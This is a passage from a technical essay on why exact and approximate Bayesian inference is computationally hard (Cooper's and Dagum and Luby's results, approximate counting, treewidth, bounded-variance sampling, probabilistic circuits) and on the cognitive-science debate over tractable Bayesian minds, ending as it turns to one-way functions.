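Relative approximation is hard even without evidence. The estimate must be within the permitted factor of the true probability $p$, so it is 0 exactly when $p$ is 0, however large the factor. In Cooper's network, the probability of $Y$ is nonzero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast method for relative approximation would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

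With absolute error, a probability of $2^{-100}$ is as good as zero, so this argument fails. But evidence makes absolute approximation hard as well. Suppose a fast method estimates every posterior with an error below 1/2. We can use it to solve 3-SAT as follows:

1. Build the network for the formula and take $Y$ = true as evidence.
2. Estimate the posterior probability that $x_1$ is true. If the estimate is above 1/2, set $x_1$ to true, and otherwise set it to false.
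3. Add that value to the evidence and do the same for $x_2$, then for $x_3$, and so on.
4. After $n$ steps, check whether the assignment satisfies the formula.

Suppose the formula is satisfiable. The procedure can go wrong only by giving a variable a value that no remaining satisfying assignment has. If none of them has $x_1$ true, the posterior is 0 and the estimate is below 1/2, so the procedure correctly picks false. If all of them have $x_1$ true, the posterior is 1 and the estimate is above 1/2, so it correctly picks true. Otherwise, either value is safe. At least one satisfying assignment therefore remains after each step, and after $n$ steps the chosen values form one. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the evidence is impossible and the estimates are meaningless, but the check at the end detects this.

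The procedure still finds a satisfying assignment of $(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3)$ when its estimates are off by up to 0.4. Three of the six satisfying assignments have $x_1$ true, so the posterior probability that $x_1$ is true is 0.5, but the method might return 0.3, and we would set $x_1$ to false. Two of the remaining three assignments have $x_2$ true. The method might return 0.3 instead of 0.67, so we would set $x_2$ to false even though true is more probable. The only satisfying assignment left has $x_3$ false, so the estimate for $x_3$ is at most 0.4 and we correctly set it to false, which gives an assignment that satisfies the formula.

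The bound of 1/2 is the best possible, because an agent that answers 1/2 to every question is never off by more than 1/2. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* concludes from the two results that "general efficient implementations will not be available".

The same argument works for excess log loss. Suppose a polynomial-time method keeps its excess loss below 1 bit on every yes/no question. When the posterior is 1, the excess loss is $-\log_2$ of the belief in "yes", so that belief must be above 1/2. When the posterior is 0, it must be below 1/2. The procedure needs nothing more, so this method would also solve 3-SAT. But an agent that always assigns probability 1/2 never has an excess loss above 1 bit. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller excess loss than that agent on all networks. This rules out a possibility that Cooper's theorem left open, that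 an agent could skip the search and lose almost nothing.

A large body of evidence isn't necessary for the result. After choosing a value for $x_1$, we could substitute it into the formula and build a new network for the shorter formula, with $Y$ as the only evidence. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that approximation "in any sense" is NP-hard even with one evidence node, if the tables may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. (The same paper gives a fast algorithm for networks without such extremes.)

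Sampling algorithms are random, so the argument must also cover methods that sometimes fail. Repeating an estimate and taking the median makes failure as rare as we like. With 100 variables, we repeat until each step fails with probability at most 1/200. If the formula is satisfiable, the whole procedure then finds a satisfying assignment at least half the time. If it isn't, the final check prevents a false "yes". RP is the class of problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm of this kind. So, as Huggins reports, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm exists for either kind of approximation unless NP is contained in RP.

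Huggins also wonders whether we limit ourselves by asking for probabilities when we could draw samples from the posterior instead. Sampling is no easier in Cooper's network, because once $Y$ is the evidence, every posterior sample contains a satisfying assignment, and drawing even one means solving the formula.

Continuous variables can make approximation hard on networks where it would otherwise be easy. On polytrees with only discrete variables, exact inference takes linear time. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) considers polytrees that also contain continuous variables, each a linear function of its continuous parents plus Gaussian noise. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an absolute error below 0.5 on these networks. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Discrete variables can act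 as coin flips that determine which numbers to include, and continuous variables can hold the running sum.

### Approximate counting with a satisfiability solver

Approximation makes inference easier in one sense, because it reduces the difficulty from that of counting to roughly that of searching. Theorists make this precise by imagining an algorithm with an NP oracle, which answers any satisfiability question in a single step. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) credits the basic theorem to Larry Stockmeyer, who showed in 1983 that an algorithm with a somewhat stronger oracle can count solutions to within a fixed factor in polynomial time. In 1986 Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that a randomized algorithm can do the same with only an NP oracle.

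The algorithm estimates the number of solutions by removing them at random until none are left. At each step, it picks a random subset of the variables and requires the number of true variables in it to be even or odd, chosen by coin flip. Each constraint removes half of the remaining solutions on average, so a formula with a million solutions keeps about a thousand after ten constraints and about one after twenty. When the oracle finds that no solution remains, the number of constraints is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the original number of solutions.

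A single run gives only a rough estimate, but combining copies of the formula makes it more precise. Ten copies joined by "and", each with its own variables, form a formula with $(\#\varphi)^{10}$ solutions. If an estimate of that number is within a factor of 4, its tenth root is within a factor of $4^{1/10}$, or about 1.15, of $\#\varphi$. A posterior is a ratio of two weighted counts, so the method works for posteriors too.

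If P = NP, a fast algorithm could replace the oracle, and approximate inference would be fast on every network. Exact counting appears much harder. Seinosuke Toda proved that one call to a counting oracle is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes that begins with P and NP.

Huggins says Roth proved that relative approximation is #P-complete, but in his abstract Roth only calls approximation "intractable". The stronger claim is also very unlikely to be true, because it would mean that a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy would then collapse to one of its lowest levels, and most theorists think it doesn't.

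Roth found that approximate counting is intractable for most of his restricted kinds of formula, including kinds for which satisfiability is easy to decide. The zero-or-nonzero argument can't explain why it is hard for monotone formulas, because they always have a solution. The security company that wants a guard in at least one of the two towns on every road illustrates another reason. Suppose there are 100 towns, and each hires a guard only if 200 fair coins all come up heads. (This is still a monotone formula, with a two-variable clause for every pairing of a coin from one town with a coin from a neighboring town.) Each placement of $k$ guards then has probability about $2^{-200k}$, and there are at most $2^{100}$ placements.

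If ten guards are the fewest that can cover every road, the probability that every road is covered is between about $2^{-2000}$ and $2^{-1900}$. If eleven are the fewest, it is between about $2^{-2200}$ and $2^{-2100}$. So an estimate off by a factor of a trillion still reveals the smallest number of guards. Finding that number is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture, stronger than P ≠ NP, that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. *Fine-grained reductions* (2017) proves that this is equivalent to the seemingly weaker claim that no algorithm approximates the number of solutions to within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ in time $2^{o(n)}/\varepsilon^2$, where $2^{o(n)}$ means less than exponential. So if either deciding whether a solution exists or approximately counting the solutions takes exponential time, the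 other does too.

### Relaxations that save nothing

People who need probabilities in practice have loosened the requirements in various ways and hoped that each would make the problem easier. Chakraborty and colleagues examined the options for counting the solutions of a formula with $n$ variables, and found that several of them bring no saving in the worst case:

| What the algorithm must deliver | Difficulty |
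|---|---|
| The exact count | #P-complete |
| A count within a fixed distance of at most $2^{n/2-2}$ | #P-complete |
| The same, with a small chance of failure | Outside the polynomial hierarchy, unless it collapses |
| Whether the count exceeds a threshold, with a small chance of failure | Outside the polynomial hierarchy, unless it collapses |
| A count within a fixed factor | Feasible with an oracle for the second level of the hierarchy |
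| The same, with a small chance of failure | Feasible with an NP oracle |

The result in the second row holds because large square numbers are far apart. The formula $\varphi$ above has three variables and six solutions. Adding a variable $x$ to form "if $x$, then $\varphi$" gives a formula with $6 + 2^3 = 14$ solutions. Joining two copies of this formula, on separate variables, with "and" gives one with $14^2 = 196$ solutions. If $\varphi$ had 5 or 7 solutions, the final count would be 169 or 225. Even an estimate that is off by 4 therefore identifies 196, and so the exact count of 6.

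This is consistent with the success of forward sampling because the tolerances are very different. With 100 variables, the second row allows an error of $2^{48}$ in a count of up to $2^{100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ in the probability. Sampling achieves an error of 0.01. An agent rarely needs sixteen decimal places to have reasonable beliefs, so Dagum and Luby's theorem is a much better reason to think that its beliefs may be poor.

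Threshold questions are hard because the answer has to change at one exact value. Chakraborty and colleagues propose leaving a gap. For example, an engineer might have to reject a design if its probability of failure is at least one in a billion and accept it if the probability is at most one in five billion, with either decision allowed in between. The algorithm adds just enough random constraints to leave about one solution if the count is at the upper threshold, then uses the oracle to check whether any solution remains. It repeats this and takes the majority answer. The proof requires the lower threshold to be less than a quarter of the upper one.

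All of this still needs an oracle, which doesn't exist. Modern satisfiability solvers are a partial substitute because they are often fast, though nobody can guarantee that they will be. Chakraborty and colleagues report that counting algorithms using these solvers scale to formulas with almost a million variables, with error bounds that are guaranteed to hold with high probability.

They also leave out some popular methods, such as Markov chains stopped long before the theory guarantees convergence, because these have no error bound. In their view, such methods are unsuitable for diagnosing a life-threatening disease when the treatment is risky. They suggest that when other researchers report speedups from relaxations with high worst-case complexity, either the guarantees didn't matter for the application or the problems belonged to an easier class. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through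 Selective Conditioning* (2013) takes a similar attitude to Dagum and Luby's result, and describes a way to break up the parts of a network that are hard to sample before running the sampler.

### The dispute in cognitive science

Many cognitive scientists describe vision, language learning or guessing what another person wants as Bayesian inference. Their models often predict behavior well in small experiments. But people also make such inferences quickly in everyday situations, where the computations in the models would take unrealistically long. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, call this the "tractability paradox".

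*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011), a letter to the editor, argues that "approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability", because for networks in general the approximate version of the problem is also NP-hard. The letter responds to the usual defense of Bayesian models, which is that the mind only approximates the computations they describe, perhaps by drawing samples or by settling for a good enough answer. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that minds probably use quick and inexact procedures. But a modeler who says only that the mind approximates, without restricting the networks, has replaced one infeasible computation with another.

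Their examples concern the most probable explanation. Finding an explanation that is nearly as probable is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is at least $q$, for any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1. Dagum and Luby's theorem supports the same conclusion for the probability of a single hypothesis, which these results don't cover.

Kwisthout and van Rooij cite 2009 work by Edward Vul and colleagues suggesting that a few samples are sometimes enough for reasonable conclusions. This is a better argument for sampling than simply calling it an approximation. Simple arithmetic makes their suggestion plausible. Suppose one of two options is right with probability 70%. An agent that knows this and always picks that option is right 70% of the time. An agent that draws one sample from the posterior and follows it is right 58% of the time, and one that follows the majority of five samples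 is right about 63% of the time. If drawing each sample takes significant time or computation, it may make sense to stop at five.

But this argument covers only the number of samples and leaves out the computation needed to draw each one. The samples must come from the posterior, and on some networks drawing even one is as hard as finding a solution to 3-SAT. Kwisthout and van Rooij add that majority voting can itself require exponentially many samples. If 60% of samples favor the better answer, about 150 are enough for 95% confidence that the majority is right. If 50.1% do, Hoeffding's bound gives about 1.5 million, and the margin over 50% can be far smaller than 0.1 percentage points.

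Modelers may still find that sampling algorithms are fast and accurate in practice. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that this can happen because the model covers every possible network, while the algorithm works well on only some of them. They concede that inference can be feasible when the inputs are restricted. For example, even the exact most probable explanation is tractable on networks of low treewidth. Their objection is to the claim that inference is feasible on all inputs, so a modeler can meet it by stating which inputs the mind handles and proving that the computation is feasible on those.

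Kwisthout and van Rooij illustrate what this would take. They distinguish three senses in which an explanation can approximate the best one. It may be almost as probable as the best one, resemble it, or be likely to be the best one. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail the others. They choose the third sense and apply it to the explanation that is most probable under the largest number of settings of the unobserved background variables.

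Their algorithm picks random settings of the background variables, computes the best explanation for each, and takes a majority vote. It is fast if the network has low treewidth, each variable has few possible values, and the background variables seldom change which explanation is best. Without the last condition, the vote may be too close to identify a winner. They describe approximation as neither "panacea nor placebo" because sampling is useful when all three conditions hold.

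They also require evidence that human inference meets these conditions, but they offer much less on this point. They argue that keeping treewidth low helps a learner avoid fitting noise, and that human learning also seems to avoid it. For the background variables, they cite theoretical work and say they know of no study that confirms the condition for the networks in people's heads.

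## The case from structure: which inference problems are easy

In 1990 Cooper concluded from his theorem that researchers should stop looking for one fast algorithm for all networks and instead design special-case, average-case and approximate algorithms. In the same year, Chavez and Cooper's *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* presented a sampling algorithm that they described as efficient in many circumstances. Researchers have since identified several network features that make inference easy. If the networks an agent uses have one of these features, the worst-case theorems don't limit the accuracy of its beliefs.

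### Summing in the right order

Suppose 100 people stand in a line and pass a yes/no message from one to the next. The first person's message is "yes" with probability 0.8, and each later person mishears the previous one 1% of the time. The last person hears "yes". What is the probability that the message started as "yes"?

The network for this problem is a chain of 100 binary variables, $x_1$ to $x_{100}$. It has $2^{100}$ joint settings, half of which agree with the evidence, so the direct method adds up about $6 \times 10^{29}$ products.

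Variable elimination avoids this work by using the rule $ab + ac = a(b + c)$. Only two tables in the chain mention $x_{99}$, so we can sum over $x_{99}$ before doing anything else:

$$m(x_{98}) = \sum_{x_{99}} P(x_{99} \mid x_{98})\,P(x_{100} = \text{yes} \mid x_{99})$$

This gives one number for each value of $x_{98}$. If the 98th person heard "yes", the number is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802. If that person heard "no", it is 0.0198. We can now drop $x_{99}$ and eliminate $x_{98}$ in the same way, then $x_{97}$, and so on.

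Each elimination takes four multiplications and two additions. After 98 of them, the numbers for $x_1$ are about 0.568 for "yes" and 0.432 for "no". Multiplying by the prior and normalizing gives a posterior of 84%. The whole calculation takes about 400 multiplications. (The line garbles the message so badly that the last person's "yes" raises the probability by only four percentage points.)

Park and Darwiche describe the general procedure, which processes the variables one at a time in a chosen order. For each variable, it multiplies all the tables that include that variable, sums the variable out of the product, and puts the resulting table back with the others. Evidence is added as extra tables with a 1 for the observed value and a 0 for every other value. The running time is proportional to the number of variables and to the size of the largest table created.

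That size can depend enormously on the order of elimination. Suppose a disease has fifty possible symptoms and we want the probability of one of them. All fifty symptom tables mention the disease, so eliminating the disease first creates a table with $2^{51}$ entries. If we eliminate the other 49 symptoms first, no table ever covers more than two variables.

### Treewidth

The width of an elimination order is one less than the number of variables in the largest table it creates. The treewidth of a network is the smallest width that any order achieves. With $n$ binary variables and treewidth $w$, variable elimination with the best order takes roughly

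$$n \times 2^{w+1}$$

steps, which is linear in the size of the network but exponential in the treewidth. The chain has treewidth 1. The formula with a thousand clauses that share no variables, which came up earlier as an example of a huge but easy problem, gives a network of treewidth 3.

Inference is much harder on grids. Suppose the variables form a square, and each depends on its neighbors above and to the left. If we eliminate them row by row, a boundary with one variable in each column always separates the finished and unfinished parts, and the next table has to cover the whole boundary. No other order keeps the tables smaller, so the treewidth equals the length of a side.

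A 10-by-10 grid therefore has treewidth 10 and needs about 200,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. A 50-by-50 grid has treewidth 50 and needs about $6 \times 10^{18}$ steps, or nearly 180 years at a billion steps a second. Its largest table would fill about 18 million gigabytes of memory. The larger grid has only 25 times as many variables, and no variable in either grid has more than two parents.

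People who build Bayesian networks often follow a rule of thumb that each variable should have few parents (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010, *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*). The grids show that this isn't enough to make inference easy. The variables must also have few possible values. If each had 100 values instead of two, a table over eleven variables would have $10^{22}$ entries.

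Finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, so programs rely on heuristics, which often find good orders. But results by Bodlaender and colleagues, which rest on a recent conjecture, suggest that any deterministic algorithm for exact inference needs memory exponential in the treewidth.

### Whether low treewidth is necessary

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argue that no algorithm, including variable elimination, is fast on networks of high treewidth in general. Their argument assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is that for some constant $c > 1$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about $c^n$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because a 3-SAT algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would refute it without showing that P = NP.

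Let $s$ be the size of a network, $G$ its graph and $w$ its treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues proved that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can decide whether a probability is above 0 in time

$$f(G) \times s^{\,o(w/\log w)}$$

for any computable function $f$. Here $o(w/\log w)$ stands for anything that grows more slowly than $w/\log w$. So the power of $s$ in the running time has to grow almost as fast as the treewidth. A polynomial-time algorithm has a fixed power, such as $s^3$, so it can't handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth.

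The proof starts from constraint satisfaction problems such as exam timetabling, where each exam needs a time slot and certain pairs of exams can't share one. In the network, each exam becomes a variable that takes every slot with equal probability, and each forbidden pair becomes a node that is true if the two slots differ. AND nodes combine these, so the last AND node has a positive probability of being true exactly when a valid timetable exists.

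This resembles Cooper's construction, but here the order in which the AND nodes join the constraints matters. An arbitrary order could connect distant parts of the network and greatly increase its treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues instead arrange the nodes to follow the structure of the original problem, which adds at most 3 to the treewidth. A lower bound that Dániel Marx proved for constraint satisfaction in 2007 then carries over to inference.

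The theorem applies to algorithms that must handle arbitrary networks, with any graph and any tables. An algorithm for a narrower class of networks can still be fast when the treewidth is high. Kwisthout and colleagues mention planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines, as a possible class of this kind, but leave the question open.

The contents of the tables can also make a problem easy. Suppose 100 fair coins are hidden, and for many overlapping groups of three an agent learns whether the number of heads is odd or even. Each finding is a linear equation modulo 2, so the agent can use Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, even when the groups overlap so much that variable elimination is impractical. This takes about a million steps and gives every coin's exact posterior probability of heads, which is always 0, 1/2 or 1. A 3-SAT problem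 can have the same graph, with an "or" constraint on each group instead of an odd-or-even one, but no fast method is known for solving 3-SAT problems in general.

### When the tables are not extreme

Approximation algorithms can take advantage of a different feature, which is how strongly each variable depends on its parents. The most important of them are refinements of likelihood weighting, which Fung and Chang, in *Weighing and Integrating Evidence for Stochastic Simulation in Bayesian Networks*, described in 1990. The weight of a sample $x$ is the probability of the evidence given the values drawn:

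$$\text{weight}(x) = \prod_{i} P(e_i \mid \text{parents of } e_i)$$

Fung and Chang tried it on a five-variable version of the brain-tumor network, in which a tumor or raised blood calcium can put the patient in a coma. The patient has severe headaches but is not in a coma. Severe headaches have probability 0.8 with a tumor and 0.6 without one. The probability of staying out of a coma is 0.95 if the patient has neither a tumor nor raised calcium, and 0.2 otherwise.

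A sample with neither condition therefore gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. A sample with raised calcium alone gets 0.12, and any sample with a tumor gets 0.16. To estimate the probability of a tumor, we divide the total weight of the samples with a tumor by the total weight of all samples. As the number of samples grows, this estimate approaches 3%, down from 8% before the evidence.

Fung and Chang found that likelihood weighting was clearly more accurate than rejection sampling or a Markov chain method for a given amount of computing time on this network, though they call such results anecdotal. They also warn that likelihood weighting reduces to rejection sampling when the observed evidence has probability 0 or 1 under every setting of its parents.

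In 1997 Dagum and Luby turned this observation into a theorem. Their local variance bound, $B$, is the largest ratio in the network between a value's highest and lowest probabilities across all settings of its variable's parents. A coma, for instance, has probability 0.8 with a tumor and 0.05 with neither condition, so its ratio is 16. Huggins points out that small probabilities are harmless if this ratio is small. A rare complication whose probability is always between one and three in a million has a ratio of at most 3.

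Cooper's networks contain exact rules, so some of their ratios are infinite. Suppose a formula with 100 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment. If the agent observes that $Y$ is true, the posterior puts all its probability on that assignment, and computing that posterior means solving the formula. If the agent instead receives only a report that $Y$ is true, and such reports are right 90% of the time, the odds of $Y$ rise ninefold from about 1 in $2^{100}$. The correct posterior for each variable is then still almost exactly 1/2, and the agent can get it right without solving the formula. The report's error rate would have to fall to around 1 in $2^{100}$ before the agent could read the solution off the posterior.

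### The bounded-variance algorithm

Dagum and Luby's algorithm approximates posteriors quickly when $B$ is not too large and there are few observations. Pradhan and Dagum, in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, describe how it works:

1. Draw samples and weight them as in likelihood weighting.
2. Divide each weight by the product of the largest table entries for the observed values. This gives a score between 0 and 1.
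3. Stop when the scores add up to a fixed total, which depends only on the accuracy required. For an error of 10% with 95% confidence, the total is about 1,170.
4. Multiply the average score by the product from step 2 to estimate the probability of the evidence.
5. Do the same again with the hypothesis fixed as if the agent had observed it, and divide the second estimate by the first.

In the coma example, the largest table entries are 0.8 and 0.95, so each weight is divided by their product, 0.76. The average score is then about 0.54, and the first run stops after about 2,200 samples. The run with the tumor fixed takes about 14,000. This stopping rule avoids the circularity that Dagum and Chavez had noticed in the standard bound, because it can be used without knowing the probability in advance. If the probability is small, the scores build up more slowly.

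Pradhan and Dagum also give a worst-case bound on the number of samples. With $k$ variables observed or queried, a relative error of $\varepsilon$ and a chance $\delta$ of failure, it is

$$N \le \frac{4B^k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For the coma example, $B$ is 16 and $k$ is 3, so the bound is about 6 million samples, hundreds of times more than the algorithm needs. Pradhan and Dagum expect the algorithm to stop well before it reaches the bound in most cases. They also show that $B$ depends only on the tables of the observed and queried variables, so the rest of the network may contain exact rules.

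The problem is the exponent $k$, which makes the bound grow exponentially with the number of observations. Suppose $B$ is only 2 and the agent asks about one variable, again with an error of 10% and 95% confidence. The bound is 3 million samples with 10 observations, 3 billion with 20, and about $3 \times 10^{18}$ with 50.

This growth is more than a flaw in the bound, because many weak pieces of evidence can add up to the equivalent of an exact rule. Suppose the agent with the 100-variable formula receives 110 independent reports that $Y$ is true, each twice as probable if $Y$ is true as if it is false. Together they multiply the odds by $2^{110}$, so $Y$ is about a thousand times as likely to be true as false, and the posterior again reveals the solution. An agent that can see and hear takes in far more than 110 pieces of evidence a day. Dagum and Luby's theorem helps such an agent only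 if few of those pieces bear on any one question, or if some other structure keeps the calculation manageable.

(Dagum and Luby also found a version of the algorithm that uses no randomness. For a network with $n$ variables it takes $2^{(\log n)^d}$ steps, where $d$ grows with the depth of the network. That is less than exponential but more than polynomial.)

Finding the best explanation (MAP) stays just as hard under these conditions, as reported in the section on exact inference. Park and Darwiche find this unsurprising, because scoring a proposed explanation requires treating its variables as if they were observed, so an explanation with many variables acts like a large body of evidence.

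MAP also restricts the order of variable elimination. The variables to be summed out must be eliminated before the variables in the explanation, because taking the maximum first gives a different result. In the example with fifty symptoms, finding the most probable combination of symptoms requires eliminating the disease first, which is the bad order that produces a table of $2^{51}$ entries. The problem is much milder if the explanation involves few variables. A doctor choosing among the combinations of ten possible diseases has only 1,024 to compare, and each takes one ordinary probability query.

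### Which combinations of restrictions help

Parameterized complexity theory is the study of which features of a problem make its running time exponential. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in time that is exponential only in some parameter $k$ and polynomial in the input size $n$, as in $2^k \times n$. With $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is about a million steps, whereas an algorithm that takes $n^k$ steps would need $10^{30}$.

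Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, sorted the known results with a version of this idea for randomized algorithms, which he had proposed in 2015. The main ones for approximating a posterior to within a fixed absolute error are these:

| What else must be limited | Is there a fast randomized algorithm? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Dagum and Luby's 1993 theorem |
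| The number of parents and of observations | No | One observation and three parents are enough for the hard cases |
| How improbable the evidence is | Yes | Rejection sampling keeps enough samples |
| The local variance bound | No | Many weak observations add up |
| The local variance bound and the number of observations | Yes | The bounded-variance algorithm |
| The total strength of dependence in the network | Yes | A sampling algorithm by Dagum and Chavez |

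(The "no" answers assume that NP-complete problems have no fast randomized algorithms.)

The last row is of limited use. To measure total dependence, Dagum and Chavez compute a ratio like the one in the local variance bound for each variable, after taking the evidence into account, and multiply these ratios. If each of 100 variables has a ratio of 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and if each has a ratio of 2, it is $2^{100}$. So a limit on total dependence requires the variables in a large network to be almost independent. Kwisthout adds that one normally can't calculate this measure beforehand, because it depends on the posteriors the algorithm is supposed to estimate.

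Treewidth doesn't appear in the table, and the evidence hardly affects treewidth. Exact and approximate inference are therefore easy for different reasons, and an agent may be able to use one when the other fails. Variable elimination is infeasible on a 50-by-50 grid with mild tables and three observations, but sampling works. On a chain with exact rules and a hundred observations, variable elimination works but sampling doesn't.

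Kwisthout also counts approximation as feasible when the posterior probability of the hypothesis isn't small, because a modest number of samples is then enough. But that holds only for samples from the posterior, and drawing those can be the hard part. Take any formula $\varphi$ with variables $x_1$ to $x_n$, add a fair coin $y$, and let the evidence be that this longer formula is true:

$$(y \land \varphi) \lor (\lnot y \land x_1 \land \dots \land x_n)$$

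If $\varphi$ has no satisfying assignment, $y$ must be false. If it has at least one, $y$ is true in at least half of the assignments that fit the evidence. Let $h$ be a hypothesis with probability 3/4 if $y$ is true and 1/4 if it is false. The posterior of $h$ is exactly 1/4 when $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable and at least 1/2 when it isn't. So $h$ is never improbable, but anyone who could estimate its posterior to within 0.1 could solve satisfiability. A probable hypothesis helps only if something else, such as fairly probable evidence, makes the samples easy to draw.

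### Choosing a model that is easy to compute with

An agent doesn't have to wait for the world to supply easy networks. It can decide to use only models in which inference is fast, such as networks of low treewidth. Probabilistic circuits are a more flexible option. A circuit is a graph of sums and products built up from simple distributions over single variables. Here is a very small one for two yes/no variables:

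$$P(a, b) = 0.3\,P_1(a)\,P_1(b) + 0.7\,P_2(a)\,P_2(b)$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are "yes" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 under $P_1$, and 0.2 and 0.1 under $P_2$. To sum out $b$, we replace its factors by 1, so the probability that $a$ is "yes" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The probability that both are "yes" is 0.23, so the posterior probability that $b$ is "yes" given that $a$ is "yes" is 0.23 / 0.41, or 56%. The same method works in a circuit with millions of nodes if the factors of each product concern separate variables, a property called decomposability. We can then compute any probability in a single pass through the circuit.

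With a model like this, an agent can answer every probability query exactly, given any evidence. The hardness theorems no longer apply to its calculations, but they do apply to finding a suitable model. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to approximate an arbitrary distribution with any model that can calculate probabilities quickly, even if the model's probability for an event is allowed to be off by almost 1/4.

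Their proof uses the long formula with the coin $y$. Let the true distribution be uniform over the formula's satisfying assignments. The true probability of $y$ is then 0 if $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable and at least 1/2 otherwise. A model whose probabilities are always off by less than 1/4 gives $y$ a probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second. If we could build such a model quickly, we could look up its probability for $y$ and know whether $\varphi$ is satisfiable. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can build, for every distribution, a tractable model with an excess log loss of at most 0.18 bits.

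The result applies to any kind of model in which marginal probabilities are fast to compute, including kinds not yet invented. Leland and Choi also show that making more kinds of query fast can require a much larger circuit. An extra property, determinism, makes it fast to find the most probable complete explanation. But some distributions that a decomposable circuit can represent with about $n^2$ nodes require exponentially many nodes if the circuit must also be deterministic, even if it only approximates the distribution. That result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

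A model can also be close to the truth overall and still give very inaccurate answers to particular questions. Suppose the probability it assigns to every event is within 0.01 of the true one. If the agent then observes something that had a probability of 0.005, the model's posterior for another event could be any value from 0 to 1. Almost any large body of evidence is improbable beforehand, so this is the usual situation for an agent that has seen a lot.

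### When the easy model is wrong

The screening test from the first section shows how this kind of error arises. One positive result gives a 15% probability of disease, and a second positive result from an independent test raises it to 77%. Suppose the laboratory just reran the same blood sample, and the rerun always repeats the first result. The second result then adds no information, and the correct probability is still 15%. An agent whose model treats the tests as independent will apply Bayes' rule correctly but arrive at 77%. Its excess log loss, measured against the correct model, is about 1.2 bits, three times as much as if it had assigned a probability of 50%.

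Here the repair is easy, because one more arrow between the two tests hardly affects the treewidth. It is harder when a domain has thousands of such links. Leaving out arrows keeps the computation fast but may make the model wrong. An agent that leaves out enough of them can compute its posteriors exactly, but it has replaced error in the computation with error in the model.

Choosing an easy model can still be worthwhile. Nobody has the true model of a patient or an economy, so the agent must choose among wrong models, and a simple one that it can compute exactly may well do better than a detailed one that it can only approximate badly. Leland and Choi's hard distributions come from logic formulas, as Cooper's networks did, so how often choosing an easy model reduces accuracy depends on what real problems are like.

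Model error is also easier to detect than computational error. An agent usually can't measure how far its belief is from a posterior it can't compute, but it can compare the log loss of two tractable models on the same outcomes. In the blood test example, a few dozen patients would be enough to show that the independent model is worse.

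## The case from cryptography: limits on prediction in the average case

The hard networks in the earlier sections encode logic formulas chosen for their difficulty, but cryptographers need problems that are hard on average. If secure codes exist, some short, fast programs generate streams of data that no fast program can predict much better than chance.

### Why NP-hardness is not enough

In the 1970s, some cryptographers hoped to design codes that an eavesdropper could read only by solving an NP-complete problem. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built a code on the subset sum problem in 1978, and a few years later Adi Shamir broke its basic version with a polynomial-time algorithm. Subset sum is NP-complete, but the instances this code produced were easy to solve.

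Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, write that NP-completeness is commonly misread to mean that a problem is hard on average. Researchers had already found algorithms that are fast on average for a great many NP-complete problems.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) uses random 3-SAT formulas with a thousand clauses per variable as an extreme example. With 100 variables and 100,000 random clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is $2^{100} \times (7/8)^{100{,}000}$, or about $2^{-19{,}165}$, so an agent that answers "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula is almost always right.

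Average-case hardness rules out such shortcuts, and it doesn't require a contrived process for generating instances. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that if any efficient process generates hard instances of some NP problem, then there are also problems, including versions of tiling and graph coloring, whose uniformly random instances are hard.

Average-case hardness alone is not enough to make a posterior hard to compute. A person might be able to write random puzzles that nobody, including that person, can solve. In Bayesian inference, the hidden cause produces the evidence, so the process that generates the puzzle also generates its answer. A hard posterior therefore requires an efficient way to produce hard problems together with their solutions. According to Liu and Pass, Impagliazzo observed that this is possible exactly when one-way functions exist.

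### One-way functions and the simplest hard posterior

A function $f$ is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it, but every randomized polynomial-time algorithm $A$ almost always fails to undo it on random inputs. Formally, for every power $c$ and all large enough $n$,

$$\Pr_{s}\big[f(A(f(s))) = f(s)\big] < \frac{1}{n^c}$$

where $s$ is a string of $n$ fair coin flips. $A$ doesn't have to recover the original $s$. Any input with the same output counts as a success.

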